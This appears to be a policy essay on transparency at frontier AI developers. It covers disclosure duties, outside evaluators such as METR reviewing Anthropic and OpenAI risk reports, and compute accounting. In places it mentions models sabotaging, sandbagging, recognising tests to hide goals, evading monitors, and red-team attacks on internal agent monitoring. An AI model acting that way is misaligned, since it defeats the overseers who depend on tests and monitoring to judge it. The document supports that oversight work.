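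| Body | What it publishes | When | Where the confidential part goes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety review body | Summary of risk assessments and results | By the day of release | The AI Office, from signatories of the EU code | Required in California, in New York from 2027 and Illinois from 2028 |
| Safety review body | Its recommendation and the conditions it set | On the day of release, or of a decision to withhold | The board's safety committee and the supervisor | Proposed, though developers do publish the final conditions |
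| Safety review body | The substance of objections, without names | Six months later | The same | Proposed, practised once by Anthropic for a model already on sale |
| Safety review body | Risks from internal use | Every three months | State officials | Confidential summary required, public version proposed |
| Safety review body | Time to check | With each generation of models | The supervisor, with raw logs | Proposed |
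| Commercial committee | Who its members are and which deals they approve | Yearly | The board | Proposed |
| Commercial committee | Whether a contract set a delivery date, and whether a failed review suspends it | Within 30 days of release | The board's safety committee, with the full contract | Proposed |
| Commercial committee | Whether the developer can withdraw the model from partners' servers, and how fast | On the day of release | The same | Proposed |
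| Board | The safety framework, with reasons for any material change | Within 30 days of a change | The AI Office, from signatories | Required in California, in New York from 2027 and Illinois from 2028 |
| Board | The map of powers | Now, and whenever it changes | The supervisor | Proposed, practised in part by OpenAI |
| Board | Each override, with the name and the reason | On the day of release | The supervisor, with the evidence | Proposed |
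| Board | How many releases reviewers challenged, changed and stopped | Yearly | The supervisor | Proposed |
| Board | Summary and redacted copy of the compliance audit | Within 30 days of receiving it | The developer keeps the original | Required in Illinois from 2028 |

AI law does not require any of the information in the commercial committee's rows, although that information would best show whether a deadline had influenced a safety decision. Halyard, for example, could state in just two sentences that it had owed Kestrel to a partner by 1 June and that a failed review would not have moved the date.

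The override would be the best single item for a developer to publish first. In most cases the entry would be one line saying there was no override. If that line were false, the company could face a penalty in California if it amounted to a misleading statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk, so readers would have some reason to believe even a denial.

Some of the proposed items could become compulsory without a new law. New York's act lets the office that enforces it consider further publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. The office could begin by asking each developer for the map of powers.

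## What outside reviewers may see and say

Under these proposals, much of what a developer withholds from the public would go to an independent supervisor. No such supervisor exists yet, but METR, a non-profit evaluator, does part of this work. It has read confidential material at several developers and published its opinion of their arguments.

Suppose Halyard, the imaginary developer, writes a risk report on its model Kestrel. It cuts one paragraph from the public version and adds a note that the paragraph contained trade secrets. An outside reviewer gets the complete report, questions the staff who wrote it and looks at their data. She then publishes a review in which she states whether the missing paragraph was about trade secrets, whether it affected her conclusion, and whether Halyard cut anything from the review itself. Readers then have an assessment of the paragraph from someone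 who earns nothing from Kestrel, though they still can't read the paragraph themselves.

The reviewer's opinion is worth little if Halyard decides what she sees. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that external evaluators often get little time, information or access to the model. The European code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term, so Halyard could offer two weeks with the finished product when the reviewer needs the training records.

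### Five missing passages

METR came close to this ideal in March 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Sabotage here means harmful actions the model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic cut five passages from the public version but gave METR the full text.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assesses how much Anthropic cut from the report, whether its stated reasons were right, whether the cuts balanced the company's interests fairly against the public's, and whether any of them mattered to METR's disagreements with the report. Anthropic labelled four of the five cuts as protecting intellectual property, but METR found that one of the four contained commercially sensitive material and no intellectual property. Anthropic gave public safety as the reason for the fifth cut, and METR thought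 "public safety and operational security" would have been more accurate.

METR concluded that publishing any of the five withheld passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk. It thought the company could have released some information from one of them with little downside. The withheld text did not greatly influence METR's conclusions.

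This helps outsiders, who could otherwise only guess whether "intellectual property" was an excuse. METR also published disagreements with the report. It was unsure about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from the company's tests, partly because the model might recognise when it was being tested.

The most interesting facts in the review were never in Anthropic's report, so the company had no need to redact them. Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions in private. It disclosed that an automated check for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power had failed to run on 4% of the tasks. It also admitted to flaws in an experiment on whether Opus 4.6 could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed, and said the model was probably worse at this than the company had reported. This made METR slightly less worried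 about that result, but slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected flaws.

METR did not judge whether Anthropic should have put such answers in its report. A check on redactions therefore does not cover what the company never wrote down, and neither do the state redaction rules. A reviewer has to ask the company about that information and then needs permission to publish the answers.

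### A survey of sixteen employees

On 8 May, according to METR's *Updates*, METR published a more critical review of the part on automated research and development in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic argued there that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field, because the model couldn't yet do the work of the company's own junior researchers.

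According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, that section had no specific redactions for METR to assess. But its argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and METR could read the survey questions while the public saw only summaries.

The crucial survey question was whether, with modest improvements to the software around it, Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 45% would have given the same answer, so even 16 such answers could not show that the chance was very low. Employees also read at the start of the survey that Anthropic would use it to help rule a dangerous level of capability in or out, which METR thought might have nudged them towards reassuring answers.

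Five of the 16 participants at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic sent follow-up messages to those five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it saw only summaries of the exchanges. If a company questions only the people who report danger, it will tend to end up with fewer such reports, even if everyone is honest.

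METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but judged the published evidence inadequate to establish this. It relied instead on other evidence, including its own tests and the months in which customers had used Opus 4.6 without credible reports of it automating any dangerous field of research. The evidence from customer use existed only because Anthropic had already released the model, so it would not have been available to anyone deciding whether to release it.

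METR expected Anthropic to make two revisions: stating that one respondent had never directly answered, and adding the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. These changes would correct the record but would not make the survey stronger evidence. METR published one review of the original text and another of the text it expected, and recommended the first to readers. This was sensible, because if it had published only the second, a company could have received a serious criticism, fixed the sentence and left no sign of the mistake.

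Anthropic could have vetoed this entire review, but it didn't, and it made no redactions. METR was free to announce from the start that it was reviewing the report. If the review had then not appeared, people would have asked why, and that probably made the veto harder to use.

### Leaving silently

METR obtained better terms for a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. The companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored those models. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their confidential information METR could publish, but had no right to approve the public report.

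METR disclosed in a footnote to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that the companies kept other ways to influence the result. Each company could leave the study without public notice at any time before it approved the use of its confidential information. METR also explicitly mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

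Letting developers withdraw silently could make the whole study misleading. Suppose five developers join, and the one with the worst monitoring withdraws a week before publication. Readers would see four fairly reassuring results and not know about the fifth developer. There is no evidence that this happened in METR's pilot, but the rules would have kept readers from finding out.

METR also admitted that its need for good relationships with the companies had affected its decisions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main question. Most careful writers would drop such a claim anyway, but it is harder to be strict about what counts as "defensible" when the company concerned decides whether to invite the reviewer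 back.

Similar pressures affected METR's work on the Hugging Face break-in, which it investigated with Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but stayed for six, over three visits, because they noticed gaps in the data, according to a Reuters account carried by The Indian Express. A more complete set of transcripts of what the agents had done arrived only on the last visit. If the investigators had kept to the plan, they would have written their report from incomplete records, and less experienced reviewers might not have noticed the gaps.

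OpenAI redacted non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from the company. They stood by their findings, praised the access they eventually got, and stated that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing. But they acknowledged that some of their drafting and redaction decisions reflected a worry that a harsh report might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. That worry is reasonable, and it gives the developer some influence over the text even if nobody asks for a change.

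### When most of the evidence is missing

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR had its fullest access so far, but the resulting report is one of its hardest to check. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR saw data on training, compute and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

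Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. According to the report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some of the cuts were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

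Readers had METR's conclusion in this case but little of what it was based on, whereas the sabotage report gave them most of the argument, and METR vouched for the five gaps. Both METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the hidden evidence. Other experts might interpret it differently, but they don't have access to it. Infobae reported METR's view that the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than is ideal.

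Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about.

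His safety argument may well be right, but outsiders can't tell from the redactions whether safety or revenue mattered more. Spreading a method that speeds up research is dangerous, and keeping it secret is commercially valuable, so a company that cared only about safety would cut many of the same passages as one that cared only about revenue. An evaluator that has seen the redacted material could at least say which cuts it would have made.

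METR's access corrected one public impression. In August, Anthropic had reported that AI was significantly speeding up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared this with the private version of the same report, where the company's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a true factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

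Anthropic's public sentence was defensible. The company had chosen confident wording over uncertain wording without deleting a fact, so no redaction rule would have caught it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Only someone with both versions could have pointed out the difference in wording, which is perhaps the best argument for giving outsiders the confidential text even when they can't publish much of it.

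### The dispute over embedded evaluators

METR carried out most of these reviews as a visitor. An embedded evaluator, by contrast, works inside the developer for longer and has nearly the same access as an employee. In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that such evaluators could publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence".

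As recently as 5 October, however, both companies were privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters. The companies feared that evaluators might take trade secrets to a rival. One source said the measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. BNN Bloomberg also carried the Reuters account on 13 October, as *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026).

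Banning evaluators from working for two developers at once would protect secrets, but few people have the right skills, and an evaluator who has seen several companies can tell when one is unusually careless. Having company employees watch evaluators would harm reviews more, because an engineer is unlikely to tell an evaluator about a skipped test while a colleague from the security team takes notes.

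The Indian Express reported that both companies disputed the account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to approve reports from new firms while the two sides got used to working together. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

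These replies don't quite contradict the sources. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over new evaluators, and one source agreed that the company's talks had changed by 8 October. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports, but a company that can define "confidential" broadly doesn't need that power to limit what is published. Reuters also saw an existing contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information in its reports without the company's consent.

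METR worked under a fairly restrictive arrangement only ten days after Amodei's promise. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, METR tested the model through an API over ten business days and drafted a summary for the system card. METR (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could then review and edit the text, and that METR approved the final version. This agreement was separate from the embedded one, so Anthropic broke no promise. But someone who read Amodei's essay and then METR's summary could easily have assumed that the new freedom already applied.

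More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, had by then signed a public letter setting out evaluators' minimum conditions: control over their own findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. On 14 October METR added its own proposals, including private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about what evaluators couldn't see.

Anthropic announced its terms the next day. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees had received office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covered.

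Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator named so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit |
| Second | More information | Without approval, but with redactions that the evaluator can publicly challenge | None |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

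SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. Starting with a trial is normal between organisations that don't know each other, but here the company judging the trial is also the one being reviewed. An evaluator that wants more access and freedom therefore has some reason to soften the criticism in its first report.

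METR can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture (how their internal parts fit together). Customers have a right to privacy, and lawyers need to give advice in confidence. Withholding the architecture is harder to justify because architecture can affect safety directly. Developers monitor models partly by reading their written reasoning, and a new architecture might move some of that reasoning to where nobody can read it. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reported that Anthropic fears leaks, since the evaluators may also work for other companies, but that it generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when they really matter. METR can ask for these details only if it knows there is something to ask about.

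Anthropic also requires embedded evaluators to have no shares in the company and no financial or operational dependence on it. Inside METR, colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. METR's November assessment, which was heavily cut, was a separate project that began earlier, as McCandlish noted. It also came with a much broader right to redact, so those cuts don't test the new terms. The first test will be how much Anthropic removes from a report by the embedded team, and whether METR objects.

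OpenAI's agreements with its four outside evaluators would match Anthropic's third tier only if those firms can publish without approval and disclose what OpenAI has cut. METR has also kept working with OpenAI, and reported on 22 October that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and had found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March. Companies seem comparatively willing to allow this kind of publication, perhaps because they can fix a weakness before anyone reads about it.

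### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators learn a great deal from staff who are willing to talk. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired three safety and alignment employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. They alleged that OpenAI had used pretexts to punish them for speaking openly about safety or working with outside researchers, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI denied this and said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information".

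Balesni wrote that the company told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He said he took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied ever doing. In an open letter, the three said they had spoken to outsiders in coordination with board members and senior executives. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reported that they also denied being the source of a press article about new OpenAI architectures that are harder to monitor. They wrote that Wang had once opened a sensitive email by accident and had told an executive about it.

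OpenAI hasn't publicly specified what each person did, at least in the statements these reports quote, so outsiders can't judge who is right. Both accounts may be partly true. If managers had routinely let staff talk to outside researchers while the written policy stayed strict, OpenAI could cite a real breach and the employees could honestly say they had followed normal practice. A company may have good reasons not to publish details of a dismissal, but it could let an independent reviewer, such as one of the evaluators it has already admitted, read the file and report whether the evidence supports the stated reason.

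The three urged OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators and not to use their own dismissal as an excuse to end those partnerships. OpenAI replied that it agreed with their recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluation. METR's report of 22 October is some evidence that the company had not stopped working with METR, though much of the work behind it may have taken place before the dismissals.

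The effect on the remaining staff could last longer. The letter described former colleagues as "afraid to speak". An employee who doesn't know which conversations are allowed will probably avoid all of them, and even an evaluator with full access to documents would then miss anything they leave out. Private interviews, which METR proposed two weeks later, would help only if employees knew that a company couldn't punish them for what they said. California's law protects staff who report a serious danger to the authorities or to a superior, but it doesn't cover conversations with METR.

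### Whether an evaluator needs power and money of its own

Rosenbacke and colleagues want outside supervisors who can stop a release. METR doesn't meet that standard, because it can publish an objection but can't delay a launch. It also depends on the companies for access, which they can refuse to renew.

METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although developers give it free use of their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months. METR could therefore survive losing any one company's goodwill, but it couldn't do the same work. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

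Some invented numbers show how an evaluator's fear of losing access could mislead readers. Suppose that 20 of 100 risk reports wrongly conclude that a model is safe. A strict evaluator objects to 16 of those 20, and also objects by mistake to 8 of the 80 sound ones. It endorses the other 76, of which 4 are wrong, or about 5%. An evaluator worried about losing access objects half as often in both groups, so it endorses 88 reports, of which 12 are wrong, or about 14%. Its endorsement gives readers much less assurance than it should, even though the evaluator never has to lie and each of its decisions might look reasonable by itself.

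A guaranteed right of access would reduce this pressure more than extra donations would. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, though it concedes the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank can't remove its examiners, because the law gives them access, and their agency has powers to act on what they find.

The argument for giving evaluators the power to stop a release is partly about timing. METR finished its review of the February risk report after Opus 4.6 had been on sale for months. If METR had concluded that the model was dangerous, Anthropic would have had to withdraw a product that customers already relied on. An evaluator who had to approve the release would get the evidence earlier, because the company couldn't launch without handing it over.

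There are good reasons not to give METR the power to block releases. Engineers may speak more freely to someone who writes reports than to someone who can cancel a year's work. An evaluator that approves releases would also share the blame if a release went wrong, and might be less willing to admit it had missed something. METR is also a private non-profit, answerable to its own board and donors. If six of its employees blocked a model that would have helped hospitals or defended computer networks, nobody outside METR could overrule them unless the contract allowed an appeal.

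A regulator with the power to stop a company may not use it either, as the Swiss regulator's handling of Credit Suisse showed. A more modest arrangement might achieve a good deal. Halyard could agree to wait ten days whenever its evaluator objects to a launch. The board would have to answer the objection in writing during that time, and the evaluator could publish a summary of the objection and the answer before the launch. The board would still make the decision, but the objection would come early enough to affect it. Ten days is probably too short for a step that nobody can undo, such as publishing a model's weights, and a public authority should have the final say on those steps.

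Common rules would also help, because each company now negotiates its own terms and can choose an evaluator that accepts them. The White House accord requires an outside evaluator but doesn't specify how the reviews should work. A planned industry standards body could set minimum terms for access, redaction and publication, so that evaluators who insisted on them wouldn't lose work to less demanding rivals. But if the developers fund the body and vote on its rules, it may adopt their existing practices as its standards. Its independence, like an evaluator's, would depend on who funds it, who can remove its leaders and whether it can publish findings its members dislike.

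### Government reviewers

A government depends less on a developer's goodwill, but official review can fail the same tests. Britain's AI Security Institute can't stop a release. The European AI Office receives full model reports, so it can check a company's argument better than almost anyone else outside the company, but this helps other people only if its officials report their conclusions.

In June 2026, the United States imposed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, restricting which foreign people and countries could receive them. Anthropic pulled both models, and the government lifted the controls after private talks. No outside evaluator has this kind of power over a developer.

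A private settlement also shows why power over releases isn't enough without disclosure. The government might have lifted the controls because Anthropic had fixed a dangerous flaw, officials had realised the danger was smaller than they thought, or the company had persuaded them that the restrictions cost too much. Each reason would justify a different level of trust in the models now. To tell which one applied, outsiders need to know what danger the officials found, what Anthropic changed, who tested the change, and which conditions the company must still meet.

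The government could give most of this information without helping an attacker. It could publish a page that named the type of danger, confirmed that a named laboratory had repeated the test after the repair, listed any continuing conditions, and stated how much it had left out and why. METR publishes roughly that much about a document it has no power to change. An agency that can take a product off the market has more reason to explain itself, because it may mistakenly restrict a safe model or let a dangerous one return.

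Officials have conflicts of interest too, although they don't share in a developer's revenue. A government that decides on a model's release may also want to buy the model, keep the country ahead of its rivals and avoid blame for an attack. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted and regulated reactors. An independent evaluator could read the confidential file on a release decision and publish a short opinion on whether the evidence supported it. The evaluator would be checking the government as METR checks Anthropic, and would need the same freedom to disclose that something was missing.

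## What cannot be checked when compute figures are secret

When METR measured how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up, its evaluators saw how much computing power the company used for training, but their readers did not. Developers rarely publish such figures, so outsiders lose three checks. Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, would show whether a law applies to the model and how far it goes beyond the last one reviewed. Evaluation compute, the computing power a model may use during a test, would show whether the test came near the model's limits. The share of its compute that a company spends on safety would show whether it is keeping its safety promises.

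### Training compute and the legal thresholds

Researchers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication. For a language model, a good approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words and pieces of words it is trained on. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave enough detail to test the formula. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the formula gives 3.15 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, close to the 3.14 × 10<sup>23</sup> that OpenAI reported.

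Suppose Halyard's model Kestrel has 200 billion active parameters and learns from 40 trillion tokens. (Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only these active ones count.) The main stage of training then takes

6 × (2 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (4 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 4.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Kestrel is well over that threshold but under half of the 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP at which California's SB 53 starts to apply. Halyard then uses another 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for reinforcement learning, which brings the total to 1.08 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, or 8% above California's threshold.

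Both laws count training done after the original run. SB 53 counts the compute used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The EU's Act counts cumulative compute, which, according to its preamble, includes compute used to improve the model before deployment, including by generating synthetic data (training material produced by an AI model). SB 53 doesn't mention synthetic data.

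That omission could decide whether SB 53 covers Kestrel. In reinforcement learning, a model first generates attempts at a task and then learns from them. Generating takes about two operations per parameter for each token and learning takes about six, so roughly a quarter of Halyard's 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of reinforcement learning goes into generating attempts. If Halyard's lawyers treated the attempts as synthetic data and left out the compute used to generate them, the total would fall to 9.3 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and Kestrel would be below the threshold. A court would probably reject this, since a model can't do reinforcement learning without making attempts, but someone would first have to find out that Halyard had counted this way.

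SB 53 doesn't require a developer to publish its training compute. If Halyard published no transparency report for Kestrel, outsiders couldn't tell whether the model was below the threshold or the company had broken the law. European officials have more information, because a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP or learning that it will.

A developer's largest models probably pass both thresholds easily, so the increase in compute from one model to the next is more useful to know. An early version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required new tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for improvements in method. Suppose Halyard had the same rule and had last tested a model that took 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train. Kestrel took exactly four times as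 much. If better methods also made each operation twice as useful, the effective increase would be eightfold, and Halyard should have tested Kestrel partway through training. Outsiders with both totals could check the fourfold increase, but would still need Halyard's estimate of how much its methods had improved to calculate the effective increase.

Without published compute totals, outsiders have to guess from indirect evidence such as price. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, took Claude Mythos's roughly fivefold higher price as some evidence that the model was about five times larger, though Anthropic may simply have charged more because it could. Even if the size estimate is right, the range for training compute is wide. A model five times larger takes five times the compute if it is trained on the same number of tokens, and 25 times if the number of tokens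 also rises fivefold.

METR's evaluators at Anthropic were confident that the recent acceleration in progress was "not due to an acceleration in the scaling of training compute", as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This rules out faster growth in compute as an explanation, but each model could still have used several times as much compute as the last. The same article reported that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. Outsiders cannot compare these models' training compute with that of the models on sale, so they cannot tell how far the company's internal models have moved beyond those the public knows about.

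### How much compute a test allowed

Training compute is also becoming a less complete measure of what a model can do. A model can often solve harder problems if it has more compute while it works, for example to reason for longer or try several approaches. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* warns that rapid growth in this use of compute could undermine rules based on training-compute thresholds. Using compute this way also makes test results harder to interpret, because a model that looks safe when tested with little compute can look dangerous when given more.

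A mathematics test shows how much the budget can matter. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, chosen for their importance and difficulty. Epoch gave five models one attempt at each, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two and the others solved none.

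Epoch then made further attempts with the same pre-release version of Astra and larger budgets, and the model solved three more problems. These solutions cost between $363 and $1,384 each, all above the original limit. Someone who saw only the official score would think Astra could solve 3% of the problems, when it could solve at least 7%. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, about eleven times as much as the official run.

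The extra money doesn't explain all of the difference. Epoch also varied the software around the model and tried most problems several times. Astra solved one of the three additional problems only once in three attempts. If its true success rate on that problem was a third, it had about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries. The number of attempts is therefore part of the budget, and it matters especially in a safety test because a criminal can keep trying until something works.

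By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. The company may have had a much better model or spent far more on each problem. Outsiders can't tell these explanations apart unless they know OpenAI's budget. Epoch had already complained in September that AI companies disclose little about how they get their best mathematical results.

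In a safety test reported in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute had seven models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network at several token limits. With 10 million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8 steps on average. Across the institute's tests, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. The best single run completed 22 steps.

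Suppose Halyard decides that Kestrel is too dangerous for general release if it can complete 15 of these steps. Halyard tests the model with 10 million tokens, finds that it completes an average of 11 steps, and publishes that number. If Kestrel gained as much from a larger budget as the most improved model in the institute's tests, it would complete about 17 steps with 100 million tokens. Halyard's report would be true, but a reader who didn't know the budget would have no reason to doubt that Kestrel was below the limit.

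To let readers judge such a result, Halyard would need to publish the budget for each attempt, the number of attempts, and whether the score was still rising when testing stopped. The last is the most useful, because a score still rising is only a lower bound, while a score flat across three budgets is some evidence that the model has reached its limit. OpenAI already treats its own results as lower bounds in general, but readers still can't tell how far above the published score a determined attacker might get.

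More compute won't help if a model recognises the test and behaves differently. Girit, Hariharan and Shor compared 19 alignment tests with 36 capability tests in a November 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*. They found that recent models are getting better at telling the two kinds apart, often because something about the setting looks fake. A published compute budget shows how much effort the testers put in, but not whether the model performed below its ability.

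### What happened to OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI promised a new team 20% of the compute it had "secured to date", to be used over the next four years. The team would work on superalignment, the problem of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Within a year, both of the team's leaders had left and OpenAI had dissolved it. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests.

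OpenAI published no figures that could have settled the matter, and figures alone might not have been enough because the promise was hard to interpret. Suppose Halyard makes the same promise when it has 100 units of compute a year, and that supply then triples every year. Over four years it will have 100 + 300 + 900 + 2,700 = 4,000 units.

| What Halyard might have meant | Compute for safety over four years | Share of all its compute |
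|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the first year's supply, once | 20 units | 0.5% |
| A fifth of the first year's supply, every year | 80 units | 2% |
| A fifth of everything | 800 units | 20% |

The words "secured to date" fit the first two readings better than the last, but a casual reader would probably remember only "20%". A company could provide 20 units and claim to have kept its promise, while its critics complained that 780 were missing. No one can check such a promise unless it states the total, the period and which work counts.

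### Dean and Larsen's proposal

In November 2026, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposed that developers regularly publish how they divide their compute and let an outside auditor check the figures, mainly to verify that a company has slowed down. An earlier proposal, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, suggested that a government could enforce a temporary pause by requiring companies to use all their compute for inference, running existing models rather than training new ones. IFP, an American think tank, would take the less drastic step of encouraging companies to move resources from automated AI research to new applications or safety work if that research crossed a threshold of severe risk. All of these plans need a way to find out what a company's chips are doing.

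Under Dean and Larsen's scheme, the company logs every job that uses its chips. Each entry gives the number of chip-hours, the type of chip, and details such as which person or AI agent started the job and which code, data or model it used. Because newer chips do more work per hour, the company converts chip-hours to a common unit, such as Nvidia H100-equivalent hours.

Staff and AI classifiers then sort the jobs. Anything that makes models more capable counts as capabilities research, even if it also makes them safer. In the researchers' invented example of a company that hasn't slowed down, capabilities research takes 64% of compute and serving customers takes 19%. Monitoring for misuse takes 4%, and research that adds little to capabilities takes another 4%. A further 2% serves customers whose conversations the company later uses for training, and 7% is idle. In their example of a company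 that has slowed down, capabilities research takes 20%, and more than half of the compute serves customers.

The company would publish such a breakdown perhaps every two weeks, with its method and an estimate of the error. It would also describe about 30 projects from outside capabilities research, picked at random with larger projects more likely to be chosen. This could catch a company that mislabels its work. If 10% of the compute reported as outside capabilities research really went to capabilities research, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project 96% of the time. If only 2% did, the chance would be about 45% for a single report, but would rise over repeated reports. Both figures assume that readers can recognise a mislabelled project from its description, which the company writes.

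Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to get around it. A company might use computing power that its logs don't cover or label capabilities research as something else. Executives might lie, or employees might hide work from them. If a customer's contract prevents the company from keeping conversations, the log would contain no transcript, so an auditor would have less evidence that the job was what the company claimed.

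They estimate that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if the company was trying hard to mislead the auditor. They reached this estimate by reasoning and don't report having tried the method at a developer. If the 6% refers to a company's total compute, a company that reported spending 20% on capabilities research might be spending 26%. That would be accurate enough to confirm that the share had fallen from about two thirds to a fifth, but too imprecise to check a promise about safety. Monitoring and non-capabilities research take only 4% each in the example, so the error could hide all of either.

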